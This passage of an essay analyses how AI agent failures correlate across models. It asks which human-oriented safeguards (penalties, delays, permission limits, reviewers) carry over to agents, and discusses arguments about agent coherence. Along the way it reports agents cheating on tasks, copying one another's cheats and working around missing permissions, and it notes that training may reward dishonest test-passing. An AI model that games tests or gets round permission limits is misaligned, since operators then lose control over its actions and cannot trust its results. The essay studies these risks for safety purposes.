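Models from different companies are not independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Forecasts may exaggerate this dependence, though. If two careful forecasters both give a candidate a 10% chance and she wins, they make the same large error even if both reasoned well.

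Programming is a better test because a correct answer was available. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 problems to 12 models. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would have. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

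People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of one program, each written by a different student. The versions failed together much more often than chance would predict, presumably because hard cases are hard for everyone. So a human reviewer isn't automatically independent. But AI models may keep making similar mistakes even as they improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that many agents will probably run on a few underlying models, because only rich organizations can afford to build the best ones.

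None of these studies measured harmful acts, so nobody knows which row of the table a real population of agents would resemble. Ordinary testing may not settle the question. Testers who want a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs need about 30,000 runs, assuming the failures are independent. If the failures all depend on one trigger, testers could do 30,000 runs without that trigger and see no failures.

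### Which remedies carry over?

Deterrence depends on the offender expecting punishment to make them worse off, and it isn't clear what would make an AI agent worse off. Nerantzi describes a common argument that a machine that can't feel pain can't suffer from a penalty. She suggests that a penalty might still influence an agent that weighs costs and benefits, much as a fine influences a company. But an agent that stops running before the penalty takes effect may have nothing to lose. The companies that build and operate agents do have something to lose, so it still makes sense to threaten them with penalties.

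Most offenders commit fewer crimes as they get older. A model doesn't mature this way, because it stays the same until its developer changes or replaces it, and the replacement may have new faults. Personal reputation has no clear counterpart either. People can learn to avoid a dishonest builder, but no copy of a model is more dishonest than another. The model as a whole can get a bad reputation, but this may be out of date once a new version appears.

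Delays also work for AI, but for a different reason. A waiting period for handguns works if the buyer calms down. If somebody pauses an AI agent for a week and restarts it with the same context, it will have about the same chance of doing the same thing. The delay is useful only if someone uses it to check what the agent is about to do.

One possible check is to start a fresh run and act only if both runs choose the same action. If failures are independent, this cuts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful act to 1 in 100 million, and the million copies would cause about one harmful act every 100 days. If the second run repeats the first one's mistake half the time, the copies would still cause about 50 a day. The check doesn't help if the same trigger leads both runs to choose the harmful act.

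Limited permissions can reduce harm whatever its cause. If each copy can spend no more than $100 a day, about 100 independent failures would cost at most about $10,000 a day. But a failure shared by a million copies could cost $100 million, so the operator also needs a limit on what all the copies can spend together. Relying on reversible actions has a similar weakness. An engineer can easily restore one deleted database, but a company might not have enough engineers to restore 10,000 on the same day.

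A capable agent may also find a way around the limits. For people, a fixed barrier is often enough because the wish to do harm fades before they get past it. An agent's effort to finish a task doesn't fade in this way, and the agent may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. The cheating that METR found suggests that pressure to complete a task can be enough to cause this without any hostility, so operators should expect some workarounds even from agents with no lasting aim. Such an agent will usually stop looking for workarounds when its run ends, whereas a terrorist group can keep looking for years. But if other agents can read the record of what it did, they may copy the method, as Vaid's agents copied cheats.

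Unlike the police or anyone trying to reform a government agency, developers can put a model back into the situation where it failed, change one detail, and run it a thousand times to see whether the detail mattered. Nobody could rerun the evening before the Challenger launch with NASA's managers. Once developers know the cause, they can retrain the model and replace every copy. Because the copies are the same, a shared failure is larger, but it is also quicker to repair.

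It is harder to know whether the repair has worked. The tests cover only situations that somebody thought of, and a model may learn to avoid a behavior in those situations but keep the tendency in others. This problem is worse for cheating than for a simple fault, such as failing to check that a folder exists, because training may already have rewarded the model for passing tests dishonestly.

### Colleagues who share a model

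Human staff have private interests, such as promotion, a quiet life or a good reputation. These can make an organization behave worse, as when Australian officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt. But people with lives outside the organization can resign, refuse to sign something or tell outsiders what is happening. After the Challenger disaster, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly gave the presidential commission documents showing that he had warned the company about the seals months before the launch.

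Unlike employees, the agents in an AI team have no careers to protect and no other employer to go to. If they share a model, they are also likely to overlook the same things. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes this from conformity, in which agents influence one another as they work, because agents with the same model can fail on the same input without any contact. Making one agent a manager and another a reviewer changes their instructions but not their training.

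The contrast with people is less sharp than this implies. NASA's newcomers often came to accept faults that had alarmed them at first, and many officials with private interests stay silent. An operator can also build a team from several companies' models, which probably helps, but less than the number of companies suggests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also summarizes research which found that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself.

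AI teams are much easier to investigate than human ones. Shen and colleagues could read all the agents' messages, whereas an inquiry into a government scheme has to rely on surviving documents and what witnesses say they remember. Investigators could also rerun a team's project with one agent's instructions changed, to measure how much that agent contributed to the result. Such experiments could partly resolve Thompson's problem of many hands.

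Agents can report wrongdoing too, if the operator gives them a way to and someone outside the team reads the reports. In Shen et al.'s consulting firm, the agents that objected could write only to colleagues, who ignored them.

### Will the inconsistency last?

The comparison with impulsive people will be of little use if AI agents soon become consistent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that incoherence creates pressure to remove it. An agent that notices it is wasting effort has a reason to change its own preferences, and its makers have a reason to build a less wasteful agent. Coherent agents also have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

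One of her examples is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership without morning access, when the original one cost $5. If the program prefers to save its owner money, it has a reason to stop making deals like this.

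Grace was replying to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behavior is consistent with maximizing some score. A creature that lies on the ground twitching might want to make exactly those twitches. Shah concluded that theorems about coherence can't show that advanced AI will pursue goals in a worrying way. Grace answered that an agent's internal state matters as well as its behavior. She imagined two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying the time together, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple is more likely to drive off eventually.

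She also thought that an agent will usually pursue its goals more forcefully once it resolves its internal conflicts. A company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different ideas will waste a lot of effort introducing policies and then scrapping them. If the company's business were harmful, it would do less harm while this continued.

Grace did not claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, but engineers can change a computer much faster than evolution changes people. She also accepted that the argument might not apply to a system that has tendencies to behave in certain ways but no real preferences. Its makers and competitors could still push such a system toward coherence.

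Pressure from makers seems the strongest of the three now. Companies compete to build agents that can finish longer tasks, and Faisal reports that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. One reader of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thought this trend made it absurd to suggest that agents could become less coherent as they became more capable.

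Another reader thought both sides might be right, because they mean different things by coherence. One is the ability to combine many actions for a single purpose, which long tasks require. The other is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could. Google can do far more than it could when it had ten employees, but its parts probably get in one another's way more. A model could likewise become much better at every task its users set without its behavior across those tasks serving a common aim.

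Makers will also correct some inconsistencies sooner than others. In another of Grace's examples, an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and then the owner's AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI has no reason to change, since its preferences are consistent once the day is taken into account, but the owner has lost money and will want it fixed. If a stranger had lost the money, the owner might never have noticed. Companies tend to correct conflicts between their aims that show up in their accounts and neglect those that harm outsiders, for example by polluting a river. The same could happen with AI agents, so that the inconsistencies most likely to last would be those that harm people who are neither the developer nor the customer.
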